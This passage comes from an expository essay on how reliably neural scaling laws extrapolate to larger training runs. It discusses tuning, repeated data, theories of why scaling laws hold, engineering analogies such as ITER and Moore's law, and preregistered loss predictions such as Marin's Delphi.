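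Small models need a long search because good settings are rare for them. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the random combinations gave a loss, measured here in bits per character, within 0.1 of the best achievable. At 134 million parameters, 28.1% did. Four random attempts therefore have about a 28% chance of finding at least one such combination at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger. If researchers make only a few attempts, the small models fall further short of their best loss than the larger ones do, so the loss appears to fall faster with size than it really does.

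Lourie and colleagues also estimate an effective number of hyperparameters, γ, roughly the number of independent ways that changing the settings affects the loss near its best value. As models grow, γ falls to about one. After M random attempts, the expected gap between the best result so far and the best possible result shrinks roughly as M^(−2/γ). Halving the gap takes about 1.4 times as many attempts if γ is 1, but four times as many if γ is 4.

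The fitted curve therefore describes the best loss that a thorough search can find, and projecting from it assumes that the large run will be well tuned too. Developers can afford that run only once, so they can't search through 256 versions of it and have to carry settings over from smaller models. The fall in sensitivity is encouraging because a larger model should lose less from slightly wrong settings. But Gopher had about a thousand times as many parameters as the largest models in this study, so applying the finding to models of that size is itself an extrapolation.

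How much easier models become to tune as they grow also depends on the architecture. Lourie and colleagues compared two positions for a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network within a manageable range. The original design, post-norm, puts these layers after each main step of the calculation, and pre-norm puts them before it. Good settings became much more common as pre-norm models grew, but only slightly more common as post-norm models did. A developer who has seen pre-norm models become easier to tune can't assume the same for a new design.

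Poor tuning can only raise the loss above the best achievable, so poor tuning of a large run can explain a loss above the curve but not one well below it. A loss well below the curve means that the curve was wrong, the recipe changed, or the small models were poorly tuned.

Even thorough tuning does not make a law reliable far from the data. Lourie and colleagues made independent fits, each based on 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near those sizes but diverged beyond them because the estimates of irreducible loss differed widely. The same uncertainty affected the comparison of pre-norm and post-norm. Post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm beyond the tested sizes when each design had its own irreducible loss, but not when they shared one. Lourie and colleagues favour pre-norm, partly because it did better near the measured sizes, where the laws are most reliable.

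### Running short of good text

Developers can control tuning but may not be able to control the supply of text. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula includes the number of training tokens but not their quality or how often the model has already seen them. The formula works as long as every run can use fresh text of the same kind.

For *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 15 trillion tokens of English web text and had 3.7 trillion left after removing near-duplicates. A run with 100 times Chinchilla's compute, divided equally between parameters and data, needs 14 trillion tokens, nearly four times as many. Books, computer code and other languages would add more, but they would change the kind of text. So the projected loss of 1.81 for that run may be for a training recipe that nobody can follow. A developer short of text has to repeat some of it or include text of lower quality.

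To study this choice, Liu and colleagues ranked their documents by quality and divided them into six groups, with the best 5% of the text in the top group. Their highest-quality mixture took 80% of its training tokens from that group. Since the training set was as large as the text it came from, the top group appeared in it about 16 times on average. Another mixture took 48% of its tokens from the top group, repeating it about 10 times. They trained an 850-million-parameter model on each mixture. The two models had similar losses early in training, but the one with more repetition improved more slowly later and finished with a higher loss, despite its higher-quality text.

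Liu and colleagues then fitted an ordinary power law in compute to models with 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters, all trained on repeated text. The law described those models well, but it predicted too low a loss for larger ones, and the error grew with compute. The effect of repetition changed as the models grew, even though the recipe had not changed in any obvious way. Liu and colleagues reduced the supply of text in proportion to the training set, so the top group in each mixture was repeated equally often at every size.

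Their own law replaces compute with an estimate of how much information the model has gained. For each quality group, this is:

information = f·M·log K·(1 − e^(−λR/log K))

Here f is a weight for quality, M is the number of unique tokens in the group, R is the average number of times the model sees them, and K is the total number of training tokens. The rate λ depends on model size. If λ/log K is 0.1, then 10 repetitions give the model 63% of the information in a group, and 16 give it 80%. So 60% more training on the same text adds only about 26% more information.

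The total information is the sum of the information from each group, and the loss is a power law in that total. Liu and colleagues fitted this law to 27 runs. It predicted the losses of models with up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion training tokens with an average error of 0.15% and a maximum of 0.96%. They also used it to choose a mixture for a model with 2.5 billion parameters, which did better with that mixture than with four others. The chosen mixture took half its tokens from the top group and nearly all the rest from the next one.

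However, Liu and colleagues calculated what they call loss from the models' accuracy on five sets of test questions, not from the error on unseen text. Their results are therefore direct evidence that the usual kind of curve fails for that measure, but only indirect evidence about the losses in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. Still, it would be surprising if training on a document a tenth time lowered the loss on new text as much as the first time.

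### The extrapolator's circle

By training the larger models, Liu and colleagues could see that the usual curve failed. A developer planning a much larger run can't make that check in advance. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* explains the general problem, which the philosopher Daniel Steel discusses in his book *Across the Boundaries*. To use a small system as a guide to a large one, we need to know that the two are alike in the ways that matter. But it seems that to know this, we would already have to know how the large system behaves, and then we wouldn't need the small one.

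One response is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Trott objects that this would make extrapolation easiest to justify when we know least, because that is when we know of the fewest differences. Steel instead recommends comparing the two systems at the stages where an important difference is likely to arise.

His main example concerns aflatoxins, which cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. Exposing people to them would be unethical, so researchers compared how rats, mice and humans metabolize them. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three species. In the second phase, mice detoxified them very effectively, but rats and humans did not. Human cells in the laboratory also showed the same type of genetic damage as the cells of living rats. The researchers could conclude that rats were the better guide to humans without observing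 the whole process in humans.

Steel's examples come from biology and the social sciences, but training runs of intermediate size can do a similar job. Suppose a laboratory has fitted a law to runs of up to 10^21 FLOP and is planning one of 10^25. It could first make runs of 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, which together would need about 11% of the final run's compute. Each would test a prediction based on the smaller runs. The laboratory could also check the conditions behind the law, such as whether the best learning rate still follows the recipe's rule and whether repeated text is losing value at the expected rate. A departure from the learning-rate rule at 10^23 FLOP would be a warning even if the loss were still close to the curve.

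These runs only partly remove the circularity, because a gap remains between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. An intermediate run closer to the final scale would give better evidence, but it would also cost more. With a run at half the final compute, for example, the laboratory would pay half the price of the final run just to test the projection.

An intermediate run can also miss a problem that appears only at full scale. Steel warns that an intervention can alter the system it acts on, and he describes an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. It helped nearly everyone at first. But landowners now had to harvest quickly, so they rented machines instead of hiring labourers, and the ties between rich and poor villagers weakened. A small trial might not have revealed this. Likewise, a run of 10^24 FLOP may have enough fresh text when the run of 10^25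 does not. In that case, the smaller run's success would be no evidence about the effects of repetition. The laboratory could limit the text in its smaller runs so that they repeat it as often as the final run will, as Liu and colleagues did. It would need to do this at several model sizes, because the effect of repetition also depends on the size of the model.

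## Explanations of scaling laws and what they justify

Intermediate runs are smaller than the planned run, so the last step of a projection needs other support. An explanation of why loss follows a power law might provide that support, if the explanation also gives a reason for the power law to continue at larger scales. How much support it would provide depends on what justifies induction.

### Facts that license an induction

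Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences of the same form. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all samples do. Some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all samples do. Chemists readily make the first inference from a few measurements, but the second is fragile, because bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Norton concludes that a fact about the subject makes an induction good, not the form of the inference. He calls this fact the material postulate of the induction. Because such facts hold only in particular domains, he says that all induction is local.

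If an extrapolation relies on a specific fact, people can investigate that fact to judge how risky the extrapolation is. The idea that "patterns usually continue" gives them no good way to do this. But anyone who relies on the uniformity of elements can check it, and will find that sulfur has several forms with different melting points.

In the strongest case, the fact and the evidence together entail the conclusion. Newton showed that if the Sun's attraction falls with distance as 1/r^n, the long axis of a nearly circular orbit rotates by an amount that depends on n. The axes of the planets' orbits stay fixed, so n is 2. Newton determined this exponent without fitting a curve to measured forces. A forecaster would like to determine a scaling law's exponent in the same way.

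One worry is that scientists must learn each licensing fact by another induction, which needs its own licensing fact. Norton replies that tracing this chain back is an ordinary part of science, though he leaves open where it ends. *The Facts of the Matter* (2022) is sympathetic to his pluralism but objects that the main disputes about induction concern its proper standards and aims, which facts alone do not settle. A developer and a lender could similarly agree on every fact about a training run and still disagree about how much evidence justifies paying for it.

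Norton does not discuss machine learning, but on his theory the power law in existing runs would be only the evidence, and a forecaster would still need a fact that makes this evidence relevant to larger runs. One candidate is that text contains learnable structure at finer and finer levels, far beyond what current models have learned, and that larger models keep learning it at the same rate. Text is more like wax than bismuth, because collections of text are mixtures and their composition varies. In a later book, Norton insists that the facts that license an inference must be true, so a merely plausible theory of scaling would not be enough.

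### Finer resolution of the data

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) builds on an idea of Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan. Photographs of a chair may have millions of pixels, but if only the camera's direction and distance vary, three numbers specify each one. In the space of all possible images, these photographs form a three-dimensional surface, called a data manifold. The theory assumes that real data also lie on a manifold whose dimension, d, is much smaller than the number of pixels or other inputs.

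A trained model in effect divides the manifold into small regions and makes a simple prediction in each. More parameters or more data allow more regions. To halve the width of every region, the model needs 2^d times as many of them, so the width shrinks as N^(−1/d). If the prediction within each region is a straight-line approximation to a smooth function, its error is proportional to the square of the width. Squaring that error to get the loss gives the fourth power of the width, and therefore

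excess loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

The same argument applies to the number of training examples. The exponent is 0.5 when d = 8 and 0.1 when d = 40.

To test this, Bahri and colleagues used one neural network, the teacher, to generate data and trained another to imitate the teacher. They could set the manifold's dimension, d, by changing the number of inputs to the teacher. The measured exponents closely matched 4/d, both for model size and for dataset size. For standard image collections, where they had to estimate d, they describe the relationship as "less clear".

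Other experiments support the idea that the exponent depends on the inputs. When Bahri and colleagues merged the 100 categories of an image collection into fewer, broader ones, performance changed but the exponent did not. Adding noise to the images strongly affected the exponent.

For language, it is unclear which exponent the theory should predict. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent for model size, 0.34, would require d to be about 12. Kaplan and colleagues found a 5% improvement per doubling, an exponent of about 0.075, which would require d to be about 53. Much of the difference comes from whether the fitted formula has a floor, so someone could make the theory agree with a wide range of estimates of d by choosing the formula after seeing the estimate.

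The dimension may also change with the level of detail. A cable looks like a line from far away but has thickness up close. Zhao and Ren note that d describes the data at the resolution the model has reached. If text has more dimensions at a finer resolution, the loss will fall more slowly once the model reaches that resolution.

Bahri and colleagues also predict when a different exponent should apply. If one resource is fixed and the other becomes far more plentiful, the loss approaches a plateau with an exponent of 1, whatever the data. For model size, this exponent applies to the width of the network. They confirmed this for small networks with several architectures and datasets. This prediction is more accurate than 4/d for natural data, but it only describes the final approach to the plateau. A developer planning a larger model trained on more text wants to know how fast the plateau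 itself falls.

### Learning features in order of frequency

Another explanation starts from the fact that some features of text are rarer than others. A feature here is anything that improves prediction, such as a fact, a grammatical pattern or a skill. Nearly every page of English gives evidence about where "the" goes, but very few pages help a model predict the next line of a proof in algebraic geometry. A model with little data learns the common features, and more data adds rarer ones.

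Zhao and Ren give a derivation that they credit to Marcus Hutter's 2021 work. They rank features from most to least common. The probability that a training example contains the feature of rank r is r^(−ζ)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Not having learned this feature adds B·r^(−β) to the loss. They assume that the examples are independent, that the model learns a feature from the first example that contains it, and that the penalties for missing features add up.

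After D examples, the expected number of appearances of feature r is D·r^(−ζ)/Z. This equals one at the rank

r* = (D/Z)^(1/ζ)

The model has probably seen most features that are more common than this and few that are rarer. The excess loss is therefore roughly the sum of the penalties beyond r*. If β is greater than 1, an integral approximates the sum:

excess loss ≈ B/(β − 1) · r*^(−(β − 1)) ∝ D^(−(β − 1)/ζ)

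With β = ζ = 1.1, the exponent is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. Ten times as much data then multiplies the number of learned ranks by about 8 and leaves 81% of the excess loss. The sharp boundary at r* is a simplification, but Zhao and Ren show that a gradual one changes the constant factor but not the exponent.

Setting β equal to ζ makes sense if every appearance of an unlearned feature adds the same amount to the loss, because the feature's total contribution is then proportional to how often it appears. The scaling exponent becomes 1 − 1/ζ, which is very sensitive to ζ when ζ is close to 1. A ζ of 1.05 gives an exponent of 0.05, and a ζ of 1.39 gives Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.28 for data. Word frequencies in natural language roughly follow Zipf's law, which corresponds to a ζ of about 1, but words are not the same as features. Predicting a scaling exponent this way would require measuring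 precisely how fast the frequencies of very rare features fall off, and these features are the hardest to count.

Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed a closely related theory in 2023. They trained networks on an artificial task made up of many separate puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned individual puzzles abruptly, but the average loss fell as a smooth power law, as the theory predicts. They then tried to find separate skills in language models by grouping tokens whose errors could be reduced by similar changes to the parameters. The frequencies of these groups roughly followed a power law, with about the slope expected from the measured scaling exponent. They called this result tentative because it depends on how well the groups correspond to real skills.

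*The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025) argues more generally that scaling laws are mainly a property of the data. On this view, any sufficiently flexible architecture would show a power law on natural text, though the constants would depend on the architecture too. The essay calls this view "pretty uncertain". A sequel, *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026), offers an explanation of why natural data would have the required structure. It describes knowledge as a tree, with broad topics dividing into narrower ones. Each narrower topic comes up less often, but there are more of them, so every level contains about the same total predictive information. If the total fell steeply from level to level, a small model would soon learn nearly everything. If it rose steeply, nearly everything would be too fine-grained for a model to learn, and the data would look like noise.

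The sequel contrasts this with a long series of tosses of a biased coin. The series looks complicated, but the only thing to learn from it is the coin's bias. Synthetic text could similarly contain trillions of tokens but offer much less to learn than that number suggests. These arguments make it plausible that natural text has structure at many levels, but they do not measure how much of it current models have yet to learn.

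If the frequencies of features determine the curve, a developer can change the curve by changing the data. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* gives a hypothetical example in which features for advanced mathematics begin at about frequency rank 1,000,000 in ordinary web text. If the developer adds enough mathematics to bring them to rank 10,000, a model could reach the same mathematical ability with about a hundredth of the resources. A curve fitted to the old text would not predict this. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) accordingly recognises clear scaling laws only for a model's loss on a fixed distribution of training text.

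### When the features run out

The derivation assumes an endless supply of ever rarer features, but the real supply must be finite because people have written only a finite amount of text about a finite number of things. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* points out that a finite source can be effectively infinite for a model much smaller than the source. This gives us reason to expect a power law for now, but also to expect it to end as models grow.

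Suppose there are 10^12 features and β = 1.1. The excess loss is then the sum of the penalties only from r* to rank 10^12. The table gives it in units of B/(β − 1).

| Rarest rank learned | Excess loss with endless features | Excess loss with 10^12 features |
|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 0.501 | 0.438 |
| 10^6 | 0.251 | 0.188 |
| 10^9 | 0.126 | 0.063 |
| 10^12 | 0.063 | 0 |
| 10^15 | 0.032 | 0 |

Up to rank 10^12, the two columns differ by a constant 0.063. Fitting a power law with a floor hides this difference because the fitted floor absorbs it. Both cases give a perfect fit with the same exponent, but in the finite case the fitted irreducible loss is 0.063 below the level where the real loss stops falling. Runs that reach only rank 10^9 therefore show no sign that the power law is about to stop. If the boundary were gradual, the curve would start to bend shortly before the end.

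An independent estimate of the entropy of text could in principle reveal the difference, but fitted loss floors vary too much with the choice of formula for the comparison to work. Nobody has measured how many useful features text contains, so nobody knows where the power law would end.

Hestness and colleagues had already divided a learning curve into three regions. With very little data, a model can do no better than a best guess, such as always choosing the most common answer, and slightly more data does not help. The power law holds in the middle region. The curve then flattens towards an irreducible error, caused by wrong labels and by anything that cannot be predicted from the input. They had reached this last region only on toy problems, so their data support the power law in the middle region but do not show how far that region extends in real applications.

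A plateau in real data can also occur because a model has run out of capacity. Zhao and Ren plot how well the Pythia models predict the last word of a passage over the course of training. The small models stop improving as the number of training tokens grows, but the largest, with 12 billion parameters, continues to improve. The small models had therefore run out of capacity while there was still more to learn from the text. A laboratory that sees a plateau could make the same comparison by training a larger model on the same text. If the larger model levels off at the same loss, a limit in the text or the training recipe is more likely to be the cause.

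### Superposition

A third theory attributes scaling laws to the way a network represents features. A language model represents each token as a list of m numbers, where m is the network's width, and it represents a feature as a direction in this m-dimensional space. At most m directions can be at right angles to each other. To represent more features than that, the model has to use directions that overlap, which researchers call superposition. When one feature is present, the overlap partly activates others, and this interference makes the predictions worse. For randomly chosen directions, the average squared overlap is 1/m, so doubling the width halves this source of error.

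Liu argues in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* that part of the loss falls as 1/m, and that another part falls as 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers, because the layers mainly reduce error by averaging. The essay combines three papers. In the first, published in 2025, Liu and two colleagues studied a small artificial model with adjustable superposition. With little superposition, the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. With strong superposition, it fell roughly as 1/m for many different frequency distributions. They also found strong superposition, and a loss that fell approximately as 1/m, in several families of openly available language models.

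This theory gives a definite exponent for model size. The number of parameters outside the embedding table, N, is proportional to ℓ × m². If ℓ and m grow in proportion, N grows as m³, and the parts of the loss due to width and depth both fall as N^(−1/3). Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted exponent of 0.34 is impressively close, but it was public years before the theory, and it is one of the constants that the replication attempt disputes. Varying the network's shape would be a better test. If only the width grows, N grows as m², so the part of the loss due to width should fall as N^(−1/2), while the part due to depth stays the same.

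Superposition also ends once m is as large as the number of features, because every feature can then have its own direction and the interference disappears. That number is unknown, and the end of the frequency law depends on it too.

The theories differ on what would change the exponent. Training the same architecture on a very different kind of text should leave the exponent for model size about the same if interference is the main cause, but should change it if the cause is the manifold or the feature frequencies. The noise experiment of Bahri and colleagues doesn't settle this, because it varied the amount of image data rather than the size of a language model. Both kinds of explanation could also be partly right, with interference explaining the penalty for a finite model in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula and rare features explaining the penalty for finite data.

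### What an explanation adds

Finding a power law does not help to choose between theories that all predict one. Zhilin Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, remarks that in deep learning the same phenomenon may allow several incompatible idealisations. This matters to a forecaster mostly because the theories give different end points for the power law. The slope could change because the data have more dimensions at a finer resolution, or improvement could stop because there are no more features to learn. Anyone who cites "the theory" in support of a projection needs to say which theory they mean and why its end point lies beyond the planned run.

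All three theories derive the power law by assuming that the data still contain much more structure than the model has captured. Their agreement therefore does not show that the power law will hold whichever theory is correct. The forecaster also needs evidence for the shared assumption, which the agreement cannot provide.

Two mechanisms operating at once also need not produce a single power law. Suppose the excess loss is x^(−0.5) + 0.1·x^(−0.1), where x is the scale of a run. The local exponent falls from 0.46 at x = 1 to 0.25 at x = 1,000 and 0.12 at x = 1,000,000, because the term that shrinks more slowly eventually dominates. A projection from the small runs would be too optimistic even though each mechanism follows its own power law exactly. This is one possible explanation for the changes of slope in a broken scaling law.

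An explanation is most useful when it predicts the exponent from something other than losses, as Newton did for gravity. The two curves that agree up to 10^21 FLOP and then diverge have compute exponents of 0.10 and 0.0823. On the manifold theory, parameters and data both have an exponent of 4/d, where d is the dimension of the data manifold, so the compute exponent is 2/d when they grow in proportion. The first curve then requires d = 20 and the second about 24. If researchers could measure the dimension of text to within 5%, they could choose between the curves, which they can't do from the training runs alone. They would first have to show that 2/d gives the right exponent for language models, and the results for natural images are not encouraging.

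Developers can also use a theory to decide what to monitor. If rare features explain the scaling law, the repetition and variety of the training text matter most, whereas if interference explains it, the shape of the network matters more. A regression alone gives no such guidance and no reason to expect the trend to change at one scale rather than another.

### Wind tunnels, ITER and Moore's law

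Engineers have long made projections about things they have not yet built, with very different kinds of support. Aircraft designers, who have some of the best, test a small model in a wind tunnel to find out how the full-size aircraft will fly. For a given shape and angle, the airflow depends mainly on two dimensionless numbers. The Reynolds number is the air's density times its speed times the aircraft's length, divided by the air's viscosity. The Mach number is the air's speed divided by the speed of sound. If both numbers are the same for the model and the aircraft, the flow equations are also the same, apart from a change of units, so measurements on the model apply directly to the aircraft.

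A one-tenth-scale model aircraft in ordinary air would need to move at ten times the speed of the full-size aircraft to match its Reynolds number, but then the model's Mach number would be too high. Engineers can raise the density of the air instead. In the early 1920s, the American aeronautics agency NACA built a wind tunnel inside a steel tank and filled it with air at about 20 atmospheres. The full-size aircraft is much larger than the model, but the engineers are not extrapolating in the variables that matter to the flow.

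Nobody has found a comparable set of numbers for training runs. A small run can match a large one's ratio of training tokens to parameters, which has no physical units, but the loss still falls as the model grows. The two runs might also share some rescaled quantity, such as the shape of the loss curve during training, but a developer would still need the scaling law to predict the large model's loss from it.

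Fusion researchers had to extrapolate when they designed ITER, an experimental reactor under construction in France. ITER is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that holds hot gas in place with magnetic fields. Its performance depends on the energy confinement time τ, which measures how long the heat stays in the gas. No theory could predict τ accurately from first principles, so in the 1990s researchers fitted a power law to measurements from about a dozen smaller tokamaks:

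τ = 0.0562 · I^0.93 · B^0.15 · P^(−0.69) · n^0.41 · M^0.19 · R^1.97 · ε^0.58 · κ^0.78

I is the electric current in the gas in millions of amperes, B the magnetic field in tesla, P the heating power in megawatts, and n the density in units of 10^19 particles per cubic metre. M is the average atomic mass of the fuel, and R is the distance in metres from the centre of the doughnut to the middle of the ring. ε is the radius of the ring's cross-section divided by R, and κ measures how elongated the cross-section is.

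The formula gives about 3.6 seconds for ITER's design values. The measurements scattered around the formula by about 15%, so if ITER deviates from it by as much as existing machines do, a 95% interval is roughly 2.7 to 4.8 seconds. This interval leaves out the uncertainty in the exponents and the possibility that the formula fails in a larger machine. ITER's R is 6.2 metres, about twice that of the largest tokamaks in the fit.

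In 2021, Geert Verdoolaege and colleagues refitted the formula with new data, some of it from machines with metal inner walls. They found that for conditions like ITER's, τ rises only slightly faster than R, whereas in the old formula it rose almost as the square of R. Doubling R alone would multiply τ by about 2.3, compared with 3.9 in the old formula. The prediction for ITER, which can't be tested until the machine operates, fell only somewhat, because other exponents also changed and partly compensated. An exponent in such a regression can therefore be badly wrong while the overall prediction changes little.

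Moore's law has yet another basis, since the trend continued partly because people expected it to and paid for it. In 1965, Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year, and in 1975 he changed the expected period to two years. His graph plots this number against time, but transistors got smaller because companies spent money on research. The companies used the expected doubling to plan when new machines and materials had to be ready. In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping up the doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

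Physics explained part of the progress in computer chips. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues showed that shrinking a transistor and its voltage together keeps the power per unit of chip area constant. This stopped working in the mid-2000s, when engineers could no longer reduce the voltage much. Processor speeds soon levelled off, although the number of transistors per chip continued to grow. A forecaster who knew Dennard's explanation, and not just the speed curve, could have asked how far the voltage could fall before extrapolating the curve with confidence.

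AI scaling laws most resemble the ITER formula. In both cases, researchers fit a power law to smaller systems, control most of the variables in it, and have a partial theory that does not fix the exponents for the real system. AI developers have the advantage of being able to train models at many intermediate sizes, while fusion researchers can't cheaply build a series of ever larger reactors. But ITER is only about twice as large as its predecessors, whereas OpenAI extrapolated to GPT-4 from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Moore's law is a better comparison for trends in AI over time, because those trends depend on how much companies spend.

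Calling a scaling law a regression does not determine how far to trust it. The newsletter Interconnects calls scaling laws a "numerical regression" but expects the loss to keep falling for a couple more orders of magnitude.

Opinions differ mainly because people disagree about how much unlearned structure future training data will contain. Those who think natural text contains far more structure than any model has learned will trust the curve for several more orders of magnitude, while those who think useful text is nearly exhausted, or that developers will replace it with much simpler synthetic text, will expect the curve to bend soon. The runs so far are compatible with both views. A reliable count of the features that current models still miss would do more to settle the question than another run in the middle of the curve.

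## How projections of training loss have turned out

No current theory predicts where a scaling law stops holding, so a forecaster also has to check how earlier projections turned out. A curve that passes close to a large model's loss is weak evidence if researchers drew it after measuring that loss. According to *Predict before you train*, every earlier scaling law for models of particle jets was drawn this way.

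### What counts as a test

In a real test, researchers fix the curve before they know the large run's result and report the error afterwards. They also report how many times more compute the large run used than the largest run in the fit, because a small error is much easier to achieve at twice the compute than at 300 times. They publish the training recipe so others can check whether the large run followed it.

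By this standard, the best evidence is a preregistered prediction, which researchers put on record before the result exists. A prediction made beforehand but published with the result is weaker, because readers must trust that it came first and can't tell whether the researchers made other predictions that failed. Tests like the one in *Skaling*, whose held-out runs already existed when the researchers chose the formula, are weaker still. A curve fitted to every available run has not yet been tested on a prediction.

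### GPT-4

OpenAI made the best-known advance prediction when it extrapolated GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It measured the loss on internal computer code that was not in the training data, and chose loss because it is less noisy than other measures. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* plots GPT-4 close to the predicted curve and describes the accuracy as high, but does not give the error as a percentage.

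OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would write short programs. HumanEval is a set of 164 Python problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that this relation held approximately for its smaller models:

−(average of log pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

The left side resembles a loss, but it uses the probability of writing a working program instead of the probability of the correct next token. It is 0.69 if the model solves every problem half the time and 0.11 if it solves every problem nine times in ten. The smaller models used for this prediction were trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI registered the prediction internally before GPT-4's training finished, using only information from before training started.

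The method uses the logarithm of the pass rate, so the pass rate must be above zero. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every small model could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report shows the results for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI reports that the predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Developers would most want a warning about the excluded problems, because a large model may solve problems that small models never solve.

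OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data or training method. Outsiders therefore can't work out the excess loss or check that the small runs followed the same recipe as GPT-4. The case is good evidence that a laboratory with full control of its recipe can extrapolate loss over four orders of magnitude of compute, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how precisely.

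### Five particle-physics models

*Predict before you train* reports most of what OpenAI withheld. Its models sort jets, which are sprays of particles from collisions, into 210 categories. The paper fits Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to 136 results from runs of 3 × 10^15 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP and uses it to predict the results of five larger models, with 16 million to 397 million parameters, that were trained afterward. The predictions were off by 0.26% on average and by 0.66% at most.

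These small errors look less impressive given that the measured losses ranged only from 0.786 to 0.758. Someone who knew the middle result in advance and predicted it for all five models would have had an average error of 0.9%. Between the second-smallest model and the largest, the loss fell by 0.0123, but the law predicted a fall of 0.0165. The law therefore overestimated the benefit of that increase in size by about a third, even though both predicted losses were within 0.4% of the measured ones.

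The five results are also not independent, because all five models processed the same amount of data, about 3 billion jets each. This was three times the limit for runs in the fit. Under the fitted constants, the data penalty accounts for about 97% of the largest model's predicted loss, although the fit could not separate this penalty from a floor anywhere between 0 and 0.2. So the researchers extrapolated only about threefold in data, the quantity that mattered most to the prediction, which is much less than they extrapolated in compute.

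The training recipe also changed. The larger models processed 16,384 jets per training step instead of 512 and went through the data almost three times, while none of the runs used to fit the law completed a single pass. The law held despite these changes, which is encouraging. But the researchers measured loss on the training batches, and the larger models had already seen most of those jets, which could have lowered their losses slightly.

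### Open predictions by Marin

Marin, a project that trains language models in public, has come closest to the full standard with Delphi, its first set of scaling runs. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the team preregistered a forecast of the final loss for a run of 10^23 FLOP with 25 billion parameters, using 1/300 of the run's compute. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss. Marin has released the recipe, the trained models and the programs that rebuild the training data.

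Delphi is also one of the ladders for which Mlodozeniec and Frei found rival curves, so Marin's success shows that the team chose a good curve, but not that the small runs ruled out the others. An accurate test this far beyond the small runs can rule out some of them. The two curves with floors of 1.7 and 1.4 are almost the same up to 10^21 FLOP but differ by about 2.3% at 300 times that compute.

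Marin then preregistered a loss of 2.252 for a sparse model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, again trained with 10^23 FLOP. Liang (2026) reports, in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, that the final loss was lower. When testing a scaling law, a loss below the prediction is as much an error as one above it. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, puts the error at less than 1%. He also says that the new recipe is theoretically 6.7 times faster than Delphi's. If that means it reaches the same loss with 6.7 times less compute, Delphi's law, though accurate for Delphi's own recipe, would have been badly wrong for the new one.

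| Model | Compute relative to largest fitted run | Error in predicted loss | Preregistered in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | At least 10,000 times | No figure published | No |
| Particle physics, 16 million parameters | 5 times | 0.66% too low | No |
| Particle physics, 35 million | 10 times | 0.34% too high | No |
| Particle physics, 67 million | 19 times | 0.04% too high | No |
| Particle physics, 126 million | 37 times | 0.02% too low | No |
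| Particle physics, 397 million | 113 times | 0.22% too low | No |
| Delphi, 25 billion | 300 times | Within 0.2% | Yes |

Marin's largest test so far began in August 2026. The model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and training it on 18 trillion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public prediction of the model's score on Paloma, a collection of texts for measuring loss. Early in September, Hall wrote that the run was matching the team's predictions. The run finished on 5 November, according to Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026). During the run, the team updated the mixture of training data and increased the length of the passages the model processes from about 4,000 tokens to 65,000. A fair comparison with the prediction has to allow for any of these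 changes that were not in the original plan.

### What a 1% error means

Even a 1% error in the loss can correspond to a large difference in compute, because most of the loss is the floor, which does not change with scale. Only 0.25 of Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 is excess loss. If the actual loss were 1% higher than predicted, the difference of 0.019 would be about 8% of the excess. With a compute exponent of 0.154, the developer would need about 1.6 times as much compute to make up the difference. An error of 0.2% would correspond to about 11% more compute.

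A given percentage error in the loss matters more as the loss approaches the floor. For the run with 100 times Chinchilla's compute, the predicted loss is 1.81, and the excess is only 0.12. A loss 1% above the prediction would be an error of about 15% in the excess, and reaching the predicted loss would then take about 2.4 times as much compute. For a $100 million run, a prediction accurate to within 1% could therefore understate the cost of reaching that loss by more than $100 million.

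A good report would include the projection's error as a share of the drop in loss from the largest fitted run to the projected one. A forecaster could then see whether the law predicted that drop or only the much larger part of the loss that hardly changes.

### Reinforcement learning

After a model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems, and the training program adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

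R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate on 1,000 problems held out from training, and R₀ is its starting value. A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

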